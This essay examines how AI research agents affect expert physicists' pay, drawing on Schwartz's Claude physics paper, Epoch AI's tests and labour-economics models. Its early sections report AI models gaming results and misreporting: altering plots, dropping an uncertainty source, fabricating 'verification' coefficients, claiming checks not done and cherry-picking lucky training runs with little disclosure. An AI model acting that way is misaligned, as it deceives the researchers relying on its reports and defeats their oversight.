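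The problem comes from particle physics. Physicists describe the shape of the debris from electron-positron collisions with a number called the C-parameter. The standard approximations for predicting how often each value occurs give nonsense at one particular value, and Schwartz wanted a correct prediction there. He first asked the leading models for the whole paper in a single prompt, and they all failed. He then had three models draw up a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages, which Claude worked through one by one, writing a summary of each. After three days Claude had finished 65 tasks and produced a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, but Schwartz found problems when he read it closely.

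Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. In one figure, it had left out one of the three sources of uncertainty in the prediction because including it made the uncertainty band too wide, and had then smoothed the curve. When Schwartz asked for proof that the formulas agreed with known results, Claude produced "verification" documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.

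The most serious mistake was in the formula on which all the later results depended. Claude had taken it from a different physical system without modifying it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz did not notice the problem at first. He needed hours to confirm the error and two sentences to explain it to Claude, which then derived the missing piece and recalculated the results. He also had to tell Claude which standard checks to run, and each one exposed more bugs. Claude took about five minutes to do a check that might have taken two weeks for a student unfamiliar with it.

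Schwartz estimates that the paper would have taken him three to five months on his own, so working with the model was roughly six to eleven times faster. The paper contains a new theorem that other physicists are using. He could work that fast only because he knew the subject well enough to find the errors, and he concluded that his expertise was essential for judging the model's accuracy.

Other models can do some of the checking. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini review Claude's calculations, and the models caught one another's mistakes. GPT also solved an integral that Claude could not. In a few places, though, all three missed the same terms. If each model independently missed one error in five, all three would miss only one in 125. But models trained on much the same literature are unlikely to err independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

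Small error rates also matter more in long projects. Suppose a project has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. On average, two steps will be wrong, and someone has to find them.

Human experts also make mistakes when checking work, as the corrected solutions in *TheoPhysEval* show. On a self-contained calculation, an agent like Astra may now be the best available check on the expert. In pure mathematics, researchers can often avoid checking errors by writing a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the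 strong nuclear force. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and few people could check it by hand. With a Lean version, experts mainly need to judge whether the formal statement means what physicists take it to mean. Schwartz had no such help, because most physics relies on approximations and no program can certify that an approximation suits a particular collision.

### Choosing a problem and inventing a method

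Schwartz thought AI still lacked "taste", the sense of which research directions might lead somewhere. He considered language models highly creative but said they could not tell in advance which of their ideas were promising. Chandra and colleagues had a similar impression. When they asked agents for new research problems, the agents focused on details that a person would find dull. A good physicist who finds a problem too hard can replace it with an easier one that is just as interesting, but in their experience agents were poor at this.

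This is weaker evidence than a test score. Chandra and colleagues say that they cannot quantify their observations and that other researchers may have had different experiences. Physicists also disagree somewhat about which problems are interesting, so part of what they call taste may be familiarity with their own community's preferences. Established professors also have some motive to believe that taste matters, since it is their greatest strength.

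Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, ran a more controlled test of invention. It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on graphics processors to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with a method that people had recently published and that neither model had seen. In that method, the model being trained learns from its own earlier mistakes.

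Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement. It also made training much slower, and after Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains from chance, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not really improve performance.

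Both models' reports overstated their results. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and used the ones that happened to score well. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's true level on average. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report left its own out. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check everything the models produced.

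This test gives only limited support to the common idea that people will supply the ideas and AI will carry them out. Epoch also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the published method. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Turning the idea into a working method was too hard for both models, even though they probably already knew it. The test covers only one invention in one field, and Epoch plans to repeat it with others.

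### Interpreting results and writing them up

In October 2026 Epoch also tried to automate its own staff's work, giving six models 11 tasks from its daily work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Reviewers marked the output against the standard they would apply to an employee, so a score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that involved judgement.

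GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted the results of a pilot experiment it ran to measure the abilities of other models. It had set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then treated the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have asked why so many runs had failed in the same way before drawing any conclusion. Asking that question requires some knowledge of how such experiments usually fail.

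Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none of the six met its standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness if a company wants to use one model to review another. Two of the Claude models did match an outside contractor at analysing a data centre.

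With an average of 82 per cent, a person still has to read and correct the work. How much time the AI saves depends on how easy its mistakes are to see. A cluttered chart, like the one Fable 5.1 produced in October despite having many examples of Epoch's house style, is obvious at a glance. An error in interpretation can take as long to find as the analysis itself took.

Writing was less of an obstacle in Schwartz's project. Claude's first draft read more like notes than a paper, left out results and contained sections it had failed to delete. Schwartz fixed most of this with repeated instructions, though he never got Claude to match his style. He has since gone back to writing his own papers, because he enjoys it and it helps him think.

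### AI is broad too

AI's strengths include broad knowledge as well as technical skill. An agent that can work on fluid flow, particle physics and black holes in the same afternoon has a much wider range than any physicist. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one person could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, and say that a specialist might struggle to solve all the problems even in her own area. Astra and Opus 5.5 each solved 46 of the 50 without web access, apparently because they had memorised much of the research literature. Someone whose main advantage is knowing a little about many fields is therefore competing with AI where it is strongest.

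Whether AI learns better than people depends on the kind of learning. Agents now pick up unfamiliar published methods far faster than people do. An agent can read a paper and adapt its equations for a few dollars, while a physicist from another speciality might need a week. Agents seem weaker at learning from their own experiments. In Epoch's invention test, models had thousands of hours of computing and achieved little. People who have spent years on failed experiments may still have an advantage in this second kind of learning.

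The same goes for intuition. Astra found an approach that worked for 49 of the 50 problems it was given. Agents were still bad at deciding which problems deserved the effort and when to abandon one.

People in these cases often contributed specialised knowledge. Schwartz recognised the wrong formula because he has spent his career on quantum field theory and has written a textbook on it. Someone with excellent general habits of rigour but no background in the subject would have been suspicious of a perfect-looking draft and might have asked Claude to check it repeatedly, as Schwartz did, but would not have known that the formula belonged to another physical system. Schwartz's deep knowledge was valuable for judging the work, but he did not need much of his practised skill in carrying it out, such as doing every integral quickly himself.

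General rigour is more useful in other cases. For example, anyone with a solid grounding in statistics could spot that a model had repeated the same training run until it got a lucky score. The mix of general and specialised knowledge that a checker needs varies with the work. Whether employers will pay well for that knowledge depends on how many people can provide it.

Physical skill does not fit the usual contrast between technical and general skills either. Schwartz advises students who want a scientific career to consider experimental work, such as reaching blindly into a vacuum chamber to tighten a steel flange by feel, or turning a micrometer knob to move a laser beam by a fraction of a millimetre. These narrow skills take practice, and he expects people to keep doing such work for the foreseeable future because a robot hand that dexterous is so hard and expensive to build.

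### How fast the boundary has moved

Schwartz judges that AI models reached the level of a first-year Harvard physics PhD student, who mostly takes courses, around August 2025 and that of a second-year student in December 2025. By extrapolation, he expects them to reach the level of a new PhD or a postdoctoral researcher around March 2027. He acknowledges that this is a blunt way to forecast and that he does not know how models will get there.

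The autumn of 2026 broadly matched his forecast. *TheoPhysEval*, which appeared in October, reported that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They had already done so in mathematics, where AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and where some of the people prompting the agents had no formal mathematical training. Results closer to physics followed within about a month. One was the Yang–Mills proof, although it left open the half of that problem known as the mass gap. In mid-November, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

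AI has also improved quickly at everyday research work. The best score on Epoch's tests rose from 65 to 82 per cent in less than a month, though some of that may reflect differences between the two rounds of testing. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and now partly automates that step.

AI models have improved less visibly at checking their work honestly. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 altered a plot to make it look right, and stronger models were still selecting lucky runs in results that Epoch published in October 2026. Once Schwartz had found an error in Claude's physics, he could correct it with a couple of sentences, but no instruction he tried fully stopped Claude from reporting checks it had not done.

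## What decides whether an expert's pay rises or falls when AI takes over some tasks?

If AI does a physicist's calculations for a few dollars, her pay could rise or fall. She loses work she used to sell, and other people may become able to do her job, but she can also finish more projects. Economists have built models to work out which effect is largest.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In the task model, a job is a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. When a machine takes over a task, workers receive a smaller share of what customers spend. But each worker also produces more, so there is more money to share.

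Suppose a job has ten tasks and customers' spending divides equally among them. If machines do three, the worker receives 70 cents of every dollar she brings in, and the machines' owners receive 30. If machines take over two more tasks, her share falls to 50 cents, so her pay rises only if she brings in more than 1.4 times as much revenue as before. Machines that do those two tasks for only slightly less than she did won't raise revenue that much, but much cheaper ones might.

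New tasks can raise workers' share of income again. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that new kinds of work also create new kinds of scarce expertise, for which employers pay extra.

Evidence from American clerks conflicts with this basic version of the model, in which two workers who lose the same share of their tasks to machines should fare alike. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks, who both lost many routine tasks to computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks' average hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks' pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number grew from about 540,000 to 1.48 million.

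### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that computers left for people. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problems that require specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost the harder tasks, such as compiling inventories and computing prices, and kept counting, weighing and stocking. Almost anyone could do the remaining work, so more people took the job and pay fell.

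Their model ranks tasks by the expertise they require. A worker who can do a difficult task can also do every easier one, and she must be able to do all the tasks in her job that machines don't do. Machines take over the easiest expert tasks first, then harder ones. In a job whose hardest task ranks at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worker becomes more productive and her pay rises as machines advance from 0.2 to 0.7. Less expert workers can't replace her because the job still includes the task at 0.8. Once machines can do that task too, only generic tasks such as greeting customers remain, and her pay immediately drops to what an unskilled worker earns. Rising pay therefore doesn't show that a job's last expert task is safe from automation.

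To test the theory, Autor and Thompson measured the expertise in thousands of tasks by the rarity of the words in official job descriptions, since specialists use terms that other people seldom meet. "Luminance", for instance, is almost a thousand times rarer than "color". They compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new, then looked at pay and employment in 303 occupations.

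A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with 18 per cent higher pay. One standard deviation is a very large change, about three-quarters of the gap between a proofreader's job and an electrician's. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with a 5 per cent fall in employment. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations whose task lists grew by 10 per cent had about 3 per cent higher pay and 14 per cent more workers.

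Because occupations might have lost tasks for reasons that also changed their pay, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if all its routine tasks in 1977 had vanished. Pay rose in occupations where the routine tasks had been the easy ones and fell where they had been the hard ones. The matching effect on employment was clear only after Autor and Thompson excluded four occupations, including telephone operators, in which employment had collapsed.

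The theory describes a tendency and does not reliably predict pay in any single occupation. On its own, the change in expertise accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in wage growth. Autor and Thompson also could not tell whether pay fell because existing workers earned less or because less skilled people joined them. Their measure underrates expertise in science, where job descriptions often use ordinary words, such as "Devises procedures for physical testing of materials" for a physicist.

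Some early evidence suggests that the pattern also holds for AI. Klein Teeselink and Carey studied job advertisements in 39 countries and found that wages rose slightly in jobs where AI could do the lower-skilled tasks, over the two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared (cited in Steele and Cruz, 2026, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*).

### Which of a doctorate's tasks were the expert ones?

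If rare words mark expertise, a physicist's technical tasks look like the expert ones. "Monte Carlo simulation of phonon scattering" is full of rare terms, while "choose a good question" uses only common words. On this reading, AI is removing the expert part of the job, which puts physicists in the same position as inventory clerks.

But pay depends on how few people can do a task, and the wording of its description is only a rough guide to that. A better test is to count the people who could do the parts of the job that AI can't. Very few people could have caught Claude's central error in Matthew Schwartz's particle physics project, so his position was more like an accounting clerk's.

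A physicist at a semiconductor company might have the job of simulating materials her manager chooses and reporting their conductivity. If AI can run the simulations reliably, her only remaining task is to pass on the numbers, and the company doesn't need a physicist for that. She and Schwartz have the same degree, but the same technology could push their pay in opposite directions. The technical work was probably the expert part of many junior researchers' jobs, because someone else supplied the judgement.

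Autor and Thompson's ranking of tasks also fits research work imperfectly. An experimental physicist may be excellent at deciding which measurements to trust but unable to write a simulation. AI lets her do simulation work, so specialists may face new competition from other PhDs with good judgement and different technical training.

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) models how automating a task changes workers' relative productivity. In the model's simplest form, a worker's output is the square root of the product of her skills at two tasks. Suppose a specialist scores 16 for technical skill and 1 for judgement, so she produces 4, while her colleague scores 1 and 9 and produces 3. If both can use an AI with a technical skill of 25 in place of their own, the specialist produces 5 and the colleague 15. The specialist is slightly better off than before, but she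 now produces a third as much as a colleague she used to outproduce.

### What cheaper research does to an expert's income

Suppose a project takes an expert 100 hours, of which 70 are technical work and 30 are judgement. If AI does the technical work for free, each project takes her 30 hours, so she can complete 100/30 ≈ 3.33 times as many in the same time.

Her income does not rise by the same factor, because she and her competitors have to cut their prices to sell the extra projects. How far prices fall depends on the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 2, a price cut of 1 per cent leads customers to buy about 2 per cent more. When every expert completes 3.33 times as many projects, the price changes by a factor of 3.33^(−1/e). Income is the number of projects multiplied by the price, so it changes by a factor of

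3.33 × 3.33^(−1/e) = 3.33^(1 − 1/e)

If e is 2, the price falls to 55 per cent of its old level and her income rises to 1.83 times what it was. If e is 0.5, customers want few extra projects even at a much lower price, so the price falls to 9 per cent of its old level and her income to 30 per cent.

This assumes that the number of experts stays the same. If it grows by a factor of n, the number of projects grows by a factor of 3.33n, and each expert's income is multiplied by 3.33 × (3.33n)^(−1/e). With e = 2 and twice as many experts, each expert's income rises by 29%.

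| Price elasticity of demand (e) | Income factor, same number of experts | Income factor, twice as many experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 2.47 | 2.07 |

When e is 2, the number of experts has to more than triple before they are worse off than they were without AI. When e is 1 or less, any entry leaves them worse off.

The price elasticity of demand for research depends on who is buying it. A funding agency with a fixed budget has an elasticity of 1, since it spends the same amount whatever each project costs. A manufacturer that needs one safety analysis per product won't buy a second if the price falls, so its elasticity is close to zero. A company searching for a better battery material might test hundreds more candidates if each test were cheap, so its elasticity could be well above 1. AI could therefore raise a physicist's pay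 in one of these markets and lower it in another.

Falling demand for experts may also cause job losses. Suppose a project takes 30 per cent as many hours as before, pay per hour stays the same, and the project's price falls in proportion to the hours. If e is the price elasticity of demand, customers then buy 3.33^e times as many projects and need 3.33^(e − 1) times as many experts. They need 3.33 times as many experts if e is 2, but only 55 per cent as many if e is 0.5. In the second case, nearly half the experts would have to find other work unless they accepted lower pay.

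The example overstates the time AI saves because it leaves out the work of checking AI's output. If checking adds 15 hours to each project, the expert completes 2.22 times as many projects instead of 3.33. With e at 2 and no entry, her income then rises by a factor of 1.49.

It may overstate the value of judgement by assuming that every project needs 30 hours of it. When simulations were expensive, a physicist earned her pay partly by guessing which of fifty crystals was worth simulating. If simulations are nearly free, a company can run all fifty and no longer needs her guess.

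Steele and Cruz give an example in which the effect of better technology depends on how easily it can replace people. A firm produces reports with 10 units of software and 10 units of analysts' time, and then its software becomes twice as effective. If software and analysts are hard to substitute for each other, output rises by 33 per cent, and the amount that an extra hour of an analyst's time adds to output rises by 78 per cent. If they are easy to substitute, output rises by 48 per cent, but the amount that an extra hour adds rises by only 8 per cent.

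Most PhDs in industry earn a salary rather than the price of a project. An employed physicist therefore gains from her higher productivity only if other employers would also pay for it, as Becker argued about general training.

### Can AI let outsiders do a specialist's work?

The worked example assumed that the number of experts might double. Whether that happens depends on how well outsiders can do the work with AI's help, which several experiments have measured. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested this with employees of a large British firm. The 78 participants all worked at the financial technology company IG Group, according to *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts*, an article reposted on Bob Morris's blog.

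The task was to plan and write articles for the company's website. One group already did this as part of their job. The second group were marketing specialists, who understood the work but had never written such articles. The third were technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists. The researchers gave randomly chosen participants an AI tool built for the company.

AI helped the marketing specialists close the gap with the regular writers much more than it helped the technology specialists. It also helped more with closing gaps in planning an article than in writing one. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reports that average quality scores with AI were 3.96 out of 5 for the regular writers, 3.92 for the marketing specialists and 3.42 for the technology specialists. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point where AI stops closing the gap the "GenAI wall".

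Interviews after the experiment suggested why. Marketing specialists shared the regular writers' understanding of what engages customers, according to Fortune (2026). The technology specialists aimed for the brevity and clarity of technical documentation, so they judged the AI's drafts by the wrong standard.

The study is small, with 78 people divided among three groups, and a web article is very different from a physics paper. But if the pattern carries over, AI should expose a physicist to competition from engineers, chemists and physicists in neighbouring specialities well before it exposes her to competition from everyone else. There are many of these neighbours, and they include people whom specialised training used to keep out of her field.

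Better AI models will probably narrow the gap between outsiders and specialists. Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, told Charter that people working in an area they don't understand are "just performing at the baseline of the model". They pass on what the AI produces and correct only blatant mistakes. If so, outsiders' scores depend mainly on how good the AI is, and the gap will disappear once the AI's unaided work is as good as a specialist's.

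That has already happened for well-posed calculations, so a chemist who typed in a question from *TheoPhysEval* would get an answer at least as reliable as a specialist's. On a longer project such as Schwartz's in December 2025, an outsider would have been left with the model's polished but faulty draft. An experiment with one tool, reported in 2025, cannot establish Vendraminelli's stronger claim, in an article reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, that no technology can "substitute for" expertise.

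Benzell and Myers list ten experiments that measured whether AI helps weaker or stronger workers more within the same job. AI narrowed the gap between them in seven (advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving) and widened it in three (investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating). In a wider review, *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that novices tend to gain most on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. More than 70 per cent of the experiments they reviewed used simple tasks, so there is least evidence on the kind of work PhDs do. Some of the novices' gains may come from pasting in the AI's answer unchanged.

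These results go out of date quickly. The best-known experiment with consultants appeared as a working paper in September 2023 but was not formally published until March 2026, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. Its participants used a model several generations older than today's.

Even the direction of the effect can change as AI improves. In Benzell and Myers's model, suppose a strong researcher scores 9 for technical skill and 4 for judgement, and a weak one scores 4 and 1. They produce 6 and 2. With an AI whose technical skill is 9, the strong researcher still produces 6 and the weak one now produces 3, so the gap narrows from 4 to 3. With an AI whose technical skill is 25, they produce 10 and 5, and the gap widens to 5, because the researchers now differ only in judgement and better AI magnifies that difference. An experiment with the first AI would therefore suggest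 that the technology reduces inequality, even though the second AI increases it.

That example assumes that people with better technical skills also have better judgement, whereas the earlier specialist and her colleague had opposite strengths. Benzell and Myers show that people with better technical skills can have worse judgement than their colleagues inside a firm, even if the two abilities rise together in the population as a whole. This can happen because a firm that hires only people of similar overall ability will tend to have some who are stronger technically and others who are stronger in judgement.

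### Paying for what is hard to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that pay will depend on whether people can measure and check a piece of work. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of work, shown here with examples from research.

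| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | A proof that a computer can verify. Pay falls towards the cost of computing. | A long calculation full of approximations. Firms are tempted to use it unchecked. |
| **Hard to automate** | Aligning a laser by hand. People keep the work. | Choosing a research direction that may pay off in twenty years. People keep the work, but nobody can easily tell who does it well. |

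Catalini and colleagues call this measurability-biased, rather than skill-biased, technical change. In their account, a long education does not protect people whose work is easy to measure. The gains go to people whose work cannot yet be measured, and to people who check machines' output and accept liability for errors.

The costs in physics already fit part of this account. If a physicist earning $80 an hour spends two hours checking a $2.33 calculation by GPT-6 Astra, her time makes up almost 99 per cent of the total cost.

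Checking may not pay well even if it accounts for a large share of the cost. If thousands of people can do it, competition will keep its price down. Customers also have to want it. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use unverified output, because doing so saves money now and others bear much of the risk. A physicist who checks calculations is likely to be paid well only where a regulator, an insurer or a demanding client insists on the checks.

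Checking may also get easier, as it already has in mathematics with the proof-checking software Lean. Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to check AI because the systems share blind spots, as Schwartz's three models did. But they also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who record their corrections supply the data that trains their replacements, so expert checkers could be scarce only temporarily. Their argument is mostly theoretical, and they do not test the parts most relevant here against wages.

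### AI that works alone and AI that assists

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, give a rival account in which pay depends on how much a person knows compared with the AI and on whether the AI works alone or only gives advice.

In their model, a person's knowledge, z, is the share of problems she can solve. Each worker attempts a problem and, if she can't solve it, takes it to a more knowledgeable "solver", who spends a fraction h of her time on each request. Suppose h is 0.2 and an expert can solve 90 per cent of problems. If each solved problem is worth 1, she would earn 0.9 working alone.

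Now suppose AI agents can solve 80 per cent of problems alone. If 25 agents each attempt one, they solve 20 and bring the expert the other five, which take up all her time. She solves half of those, for a total of 22.5. Renting the agents costs 20, because each could have earned 0.8 without her. She keeps 2.5, the value of the problems she solved that the agents couldn't.

If the AI can only give advice, the expert has no AI agents to supervise. The advice is also nearly free, because the machines generate no income by working alone, so a person who could solve 30 per cent of problems can now solve 80 per cent and keep all the proceeds. The expert can still supervise people. Workers who can solve 60 per cent of problems bring her four in ten, so she has time for 12.5 of them. Each produces 0.9 with her help but won't work for less than the 0.8 they can earn with the AI's advice, so she earns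 at most 12.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 1.25.

AI that works alone mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that only assists mainly benefits the least knowledgeable. Total output is higher when AI works alone. Ide and Talamàs think this explains some of the conflict in the evidence, since many of the experiments in which novices gained most tested AI as an assistant. Research work is now moving towards AI that works alone, since OpenAI's agents already complete many short research tasks without help.

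Experts gain from supervising AI agents only while they know more than the agents. An expert supervising agents that can solve a share z of problems earns (0.9 − z)/(0.2 × (1 − z)). If the agents improve from 80 to 89 per cent, her earnings fall from 2.5 to 0.45, less than the 0.9 she would earn working alone. People who knew only slightly more than their colleagues before AI can also stop being solvers and return to routine work. Many PhDs with a few years' experience may be in this middle group.

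The model represents knowledge as a single number, so it can't describe a physicist who knows more than AI about semiconductors and less about everything else. Ide and Talamàs also assume that there are always more problems worth solving than people and machines can attempt. This rules out the case in the worked example where demand is inelastic and experts' income falls to 30% of its earlier level.

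The two accounts differ most clearly on hard problems whose answers are easy to check. Ide and Talamàs would expect a brilliant mathematician to prosper as long as she can solve problems that AI cannot. Catalini and colleagues would expect AI to catch up quickly, because a proof that a computer can check gives it a clear target. AI's progress on famous problems during 2026 favours the second view. The accounts also differ on an engineer with ordinary knowledge who signs safety reports and is liable for mistakes. Catalini and colleagues would expect her pay to hold up, while in Ide and Talamàs's model she has no advantage.

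In research, the person who knows most is often the only one who can check the result. Schwartz was both solver and verifier, so both accounts would predict high pay for him.

### When AI does every task

In Autor and Thompson's model, if AI could do every expert task, all jobs would consist of generic tasks that anyone can do. Everyone would earn the same wage, so a doctorate would no longer earn a premium. That wage would still rise as machines improved, because the model assumes that some generic tasks always need a person and that cheaper machines make those tasks more valuable.

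In Ide and Talamàs's model, someone who can solve every problem earns 1/h by supervising agents, or 5 in the example, as long as the agents sometimes need her help. Her pay stays at that level as the agents improve, then falls without warning to 1, the same as any agent earns, once they can solve everything themselves.

If machines could also do the generic tasks, nobody would pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. For example, if an agent does a day's calculation for $2.33, a physicist can charge no more than $2.33 for that day, at least to customers who are happy with the agent's answer. How far wages would fall depends on how scarce computing power remained. If there were always more useful work than machines could do, computing power would stay expensive and people could still earn a living from the work left over. If companies could keep adding cheap computing power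 until the useful work ran out, wages would fall with the price of computing power.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe growth models, including one by Korinek and Suh, of how rising automation divides income between workers and owners of capital. In the extreme case, most income would come from owning machines or from government payments, and it would matter little whether a person's training had been broad or narrow. Catalini and colleagues expect some paid work to survive where customers value human connection or status. A university might still employ a physicist because students want a person to teach them, but her pay would no longer depend on what she could discover.

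## Do rigour, learning ability and intuition carry over to a new field?

A physicist whose simulations have lost their market value can still earn a good living if her rigour, learning ability and intuition work in another field. Psychologists call this transfer. Near transfer means using a skill on a similar task, as when a car driver learns to drive a van, and far transfer means using it on a very different one. Moving to a neighbouring speciality needs only near transfer. But AI can now do calculations in many branches of physics, so a physicist who wants work that AI does badly may have to move to a very different field, which needs far transfer.

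### Strengthening the mind or teaching a rule

For centuries European schools taught Latin, Greek and mathematics partly in the belief that hard subjects make people better at thinking about everything else. The psychologist Edward Thorndike tested this belief in the early 1900s. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett recount one of his experiments in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988). People who practised estimating the areas of rectangles improved little at estimating rectangles of another size and shape. Thorndike concluded that "training the mind means the development of thousands of particular independent capacities". Later psychologists found that people who had solved one puzzle did no better on another that had the same logical structure but told a different story.

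In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled more recent experiments in which people learned chess or music or practised memory exercises. Gains in other abilities, such as mathematics, were small on average and shrank towards zero in the better experiments, which gave the comparison group some other engaging activity. Sala, Gobet and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a broader review in 2019. Many participants were children, and the training usually lasted weeks or months, so these experiments cannot rule out an effect from five years of research. But they make it hard to believe that difficult work strengthens the mind in general.

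Teaching people a particular rule can work better, depending on the rule. In a puzzle by Peter Wason, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards to turn over to check that every vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. In one experiment, about 20 per cent of people solved the puzzle, but about 60 per cent solved a version with the same logic that concerned permission to do something. A university course in logic did not help people with such problems, but a short lesson on how obligations work did.

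Training in statistics carried over further. Nisbett and other colleagues gave people a brief lesson on the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are more reliable than small ones. Afterwards, participants reasoned better about everyday problems, and a lesson that used examples from one subject helped them just as much in others. Neilens's *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking* (2005) also found that teaching people this law improved their reasoning, but the training eliminated bias only in their written justifications. People may be able to explain a rule in a new setting before they use it there unprompted.

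### Rigour in four kinds of graduate school

Lehman and colleagues studied whether graduate school teaches rules that people use elsewhere. In autumn 1983 they tested nearly 400 first-year students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan, and about 160 students at least two years ahead of them. Two years later they retested 206 of the first-year students.

The test covered statistics, research method, conditional logic and verbal reasoning. In one statistical question, test-takers had to explain why no baseball player has ever finished a season with a .450 batting average, although the leading batter averages about that after two weeks. The best answer is that a high early average may be luck. In a question on method, a mayor credits his police chief with a 12 per cent fall in crime, and the most damaging reply is that crime fell by 18 per cent in two similar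 cities nearby. The conditional logic questions included, for example, deciding which health forms an airport official must turn over to check that everyone entering the country has had a cholera inoculation. The verbal reasoning questions were similar to those in graduate admissions tests.

After two years of study, psychology and medical students reasoned much better about statistics and method, while law and chemistry students did not improve significantly. Psychology, medical and law students improved at conditional logic, but chemistry students again did not. Verbal reasoning scores rose by 4 to 14 per cent in all four groups. Practice on the test does not explain these gains, since 129 medical students who took it twice in six weeks scored no higher the second time.

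The pattern matches what the courses teach. Psychology students learn statistics and design experiments with control groups. Medical students hear constantly about false positives and about habits that go together, such as smoking and drinking coffee. Law students practise reasoning about permissions and obligations. Chemistry students learned no statistics in their first two years and mostly studied reactions in which a given cause always produces the same effect.

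Chemistry also shows how the effect of dropout can be mistaken for the effect of training. Nearly half of Michigan's chemistry students dropped out. Those who left had averaged 1,676 on the admissions exam, against 1,880 for those who stayed. Their departure would raise the class average by about 100 points even if nobody learned anything. Comparing third-year with first-year students is therefore biased in chemistry's favour, yet the comparison still showed no gain.

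Lehman and colleagues repeated part of the study at the University of California, Los Angeles, where they separated psychologists in social fields, such as clinical and developmental psychology, from those in fields closer to natural science, such as physiological psychology. The table gives the percentage of questions each group answered correctly, adjusted for admissions scores.

| Students at UCLA | Statistics and method, first year | Statistics and method, third year | Conditional logic, first year | Conditional logic, third year |
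|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science psychologists | 40.5 | 64.2 | 32.7 | 51.6 |
| Natural science psychologists | 47.4 | 36.1 | 53.3 | 36.1 |
| Chemists | 29.0 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 31.3 |

The falls in score could easily be chance, because there were only eight or nine natural science psychologists in each year. But these students didn't improve on the test, even though they learned the same formal statistics as the social science psychologists. The two groups differed most on questions about everyday life. Lehman and colleagues think the social science psychologists improved because their research made them regularly apply the rules to ordinary human behaviour. If they are right, people can apply a rule of good reasoning to problems very different from those they learned it on, provided they practise it on varied material.

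The study did not include physicists. A particle physicist who spends years deciding whether a bump in the data is a fluke gets much the same practice as the psychologists in the study, while a theorist who solves exact equations may be closer to the chemists. Two people with physics doctorates could therefore bring quite different amounts of rigour to a hospital or a bank. An employer would learn more from what each did every day than from the degree's name.

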